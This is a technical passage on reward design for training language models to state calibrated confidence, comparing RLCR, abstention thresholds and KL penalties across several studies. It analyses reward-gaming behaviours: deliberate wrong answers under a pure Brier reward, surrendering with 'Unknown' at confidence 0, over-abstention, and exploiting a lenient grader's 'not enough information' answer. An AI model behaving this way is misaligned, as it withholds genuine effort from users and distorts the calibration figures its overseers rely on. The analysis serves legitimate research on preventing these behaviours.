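The argument relies on the assumption that the accuracy confidence should match is fixed. Suppose average confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, and training turns 10% of all responses from wrong to right. Average confidence rises by 1 percentage point but accuracy rises by 10, so the model becomes less overconfident. When confidence rises only because wrong answers become right, it can't rise faster than accuracy, because average confidence on right and wrong answers can't differ by more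 than 1. The claimed conflict is therefore not a general obstacle to training accuracy and calibration together.

The experiments are harder to dismiss, although their results are mixed. In the mathematics tests, RLCR's average accuracy was 56.5%, 4.3 points below the separated method. The correctness-only control scored 60.4% when the team calculated confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when the model had to write its confidence, only 0.9 points above RLCR. RLCR did better than this second version of the control on three tests and worse on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. RLCR was behind on all three programming tests, averaging 48.2% against 51.4%.

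Other teams found smaller losses. In four comparisons by Damani and colleagues, covering three model families, RLCR was between 0.2 and 0.9 points less accurate than the control. Tan and colleagues compared the same two rewards on ten combinations of dataset and difficulty. RLCR was less accurate on nine, but never by much more than 2 points. Wu and colleagues found gains in accuracy, such as 75.5% against 70.5% on AIME 2024. Joint training probably lowers accuracy slightly in most settings, and may lower it more on hard reasoning and programming problems.

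One possible reason is that under the RLCR formula, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one. That difference is 1.8 at c = 0.9 but only 0.4 at c = 0.2, while under a correctness-only reward it is always 1. RLCR thus gives the model less incentive to get hard questions right. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues on Big-Math, where RLCR lost 0.1 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. It may not explain the results of Ma and colleagues, because their version of GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which would largely cancel the effect. Masking removes the problem either way, because the answer then always receives the full correctness reward. It is therefore a sensible choice when a model has to keep improving on problems it usually fails.

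### Penalties for drifting from the original model

Many training programs subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence multiplied by a weight β. Damani and colleagues trained without it. They note that it might slow the collapse caused by a pure calibration reward but would not remove the pressure to lower accuracy.

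The protection the penalty gives depends on β. By a standard result, if one response earns Δ more than another on average, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the original odds of the first over the second by e^(Δ/β). When the Brier score is the only reward and p = 0.2, a deliberate wrong answer earns 0.16 more on average than an honest attempt. Suppose the original model gives a deliberate wrong answer once in 1,000 responses. At β = 0.01, the best policy multiplies the odds by about nine million and almost always gives a deliberate wrong answer. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by only about five, and deliberate wrong answers remain rare.

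But the larger β also limits how much the model learns to report its confidence honestly. At p = 0.6, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.6 gains 0.09, so at β = 0.1 the odds of the honest report grow by a factor of only 2.5. A model that started out nearly always stating 0.9 would continue to do so. Protection is also weakest on hard questions, where the original model may already decline to answer fairly often. If it says "unknown" with confidence 0 in 20% of its responses, the same penalty lets that rise to 55%.

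The penalty is better at preventing changes that earn no reward, such as broken text or random numbers between the answer tags. It cannot make up for a formula that rewards wrong answers.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Instead of suppressing "I don't know", a designer can allow it and give it a fixed value. In a scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An attempt then earns on average

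p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is above t, so the model should answer only then and otherwise abstain. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. In the 100-question example, the model should then answer the 50 easy questions, which earn 0.6 points each on average, and abstain on the rest.

The same rule can score a stated confidence c if, as in the earlier derivation of RLCR, each reader accepts an answer only when c reaches a personal threshold t. A designer can add up the rewards over all thresholds, giving each one a weight w(t). Tan and colleagues write the expected total in a form equivalent to

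∫₀ᶜ w(t) × (p − t)/(1 − t) dt.

Each threshold below p adds to the total and each threshold above p subtracts from it, so the total is highest when the sum stops at p. The best report is therefore c = p, and the scoring rule is strictly proper if every weight is positive. The best attainable reward also rises with p, and a deliberate wrong answer with c = 0 earns nothing. A reward based on permitted abstention therefore encourages the model both to report its confidence honestly and to try to answer correctly.

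Weighting each threshold t by w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues could weight the thresholds equally because they had rescaled the rewards at each one. Without that rescaling, equal weights give a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

This formula is as sound as RLCR in theory but can work poorly in training. When Tan and colleagues used it on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 33% of the easiest problems right, compared with 53% for the control. A wrong answer at c = 0.99 loses about 3.6 points under this formula, so penalties for early overconfidence may have outweighed the reward for correct answers.

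### What models learned from thresholds

Wu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model directly on the scoring rule. For each question, they drew a random threshold t, stated it and the rule in the prompt, and rewarded the model by that rule. The model did not learn to use the threshold. Its refusal rate hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty. The label for this over-abstention is "observed under a related reward", because the model stated no confidence.

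Wu and colleagues blame the noise that comes from changing the threshold for every question, but the size of the penalties may also be a cause. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 99 at t = 0.99 and 999 at t = 0.999, and the average penalty over evenly spread thresholds is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to read the threshold therefore does best by refusing every question. The team used GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards. This would have reduced the effect but probably not removed it.

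They then trained the model to state its confidence under the RLCR reward and applied the thresholds afterwards. On BeyondAIME, accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for the correctness-only control. Calibration error fell from 0.560 to 0.177, and AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.902. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the RLCR reward reduced accuracy.

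The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the model trained on mathematics got 5.8% of questions right. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original model, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. But its Brier score was 0.341, much worse than the 0.055 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0.058. Wu and colleagues point out that its calibration error of 0.459 was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, but an error of that size means its confidence was still far too high.

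They also tried partial abstention, where a model answers in full but marks the steps it doubts. The model stated a confidence for each step, but the grader checked only the final answer, so the team had to combine the step values into one overall confidence for the reward. They tried the product of the values and the lowest value. The product can be misleading because it can be low even when the model states high confidence in every step. Ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to 0.11, which suits a response that is probably wrong, but a reader who checks any single step sees 80% confidence. The model could even lower the product by splitting its solution into more steps. With the lowest value, the overall confidence can be low only if the model states low confidence in at least one step. On BeyondAIME, this produced better confidence for individual steps than the product did, with an AUROC of 0.788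 against 0.741.

### Abstaining too often

Damani and colleagues tested a reward with a single threshold, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule at t = 0.5 on a different scale. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, only slightly better than the control's 0.37. This is unsurprising, because the model was trained only to judge whether p was above or below 0.5. At test time, the team told it never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. The result shows that training for abstention is a poor way to get calibrated probabilities, but it is little evidence of how well the model abstains.

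They also warn that abstention can stop a model from improving. Suppose the model has a 0.05 chance of solving a problem, and training samples its responses in groups of 32. If the model always tries, 81% of groups contain at least one success for training to reinforce. If it abstains nine times out of ten, only 15% do, and the model may not learn to solve a problem that further training might have made easy. The safest solution is to have the model attempt everything during training and to apply a threshold to its stated confidence afterwards. If abstention has to be part of training, the designer can forbid it in some of the sampled responses, or introduce it only once accuracy has stopped rising.

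Wu and colleagues propose two checks that catch both kinds of error. A model should get more than a share t of the questions it answers right, and it should be declining questions of which it would have got less than a share t right. If t is 0.5 and the model gets 120 of 200 declined questions (60%) right when made to answer them, it abstains too much. Such a model may also have become less accurate, so the designer should run the correctness-only control on the same 200 questions.

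### "Unknown", with a confidence of 0

The response that Tan and colleagues found in training, "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, is honest in a narrow sense, because the grader will not accept "Unknown". But the reader can't tell from it how good the model's best guess would have been. On the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA, the correctness-only control was still right 21% of the time. "Probably Lisbon, confidence 0.2" would be more useful than "Unknown" because it includes the guess, which a cautious reader can still ignore.

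If the instructions require a best guess, such a response is therefore surrender whenever the model had a fair chance of success. If they allow abstention below a threshold, the response is legitimate when the control's success rate on similar questions is below that threshold. The reward should match the instructions. Under RLCR, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p², so if an explicit "I don't know" is given a reward of t², abstaining is the better choice exactly when p is below t. A reward of 0.04 sets the threshold at 0.2, and a reward of 0.25 sets it at 0.5. The parser should put these abstentions in a separate category and leave them out of the calibration figures, because many certain failures at confidence 0 would make the model look better calibrated than it is. The share of questions declined should be reported alongside those figures.

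Questions that lack the necessary information need a different rule. The grader could count "there is not enough information" as a correct answer, which the model could then give with high confidence. But the grader must accept it only when the question really can't be answered. In the training data of Damani and colleagues, two thirds of the questions lack at least one of the necessary paragraphs. If the grader accepted the phrase for all of those, a model could write it every time with a confidence of 0.67 and get an average reward of 0.44 per question without reading anything. A model that tried to answer every question, with a 0.6 chance of being right, would average only 0.36.
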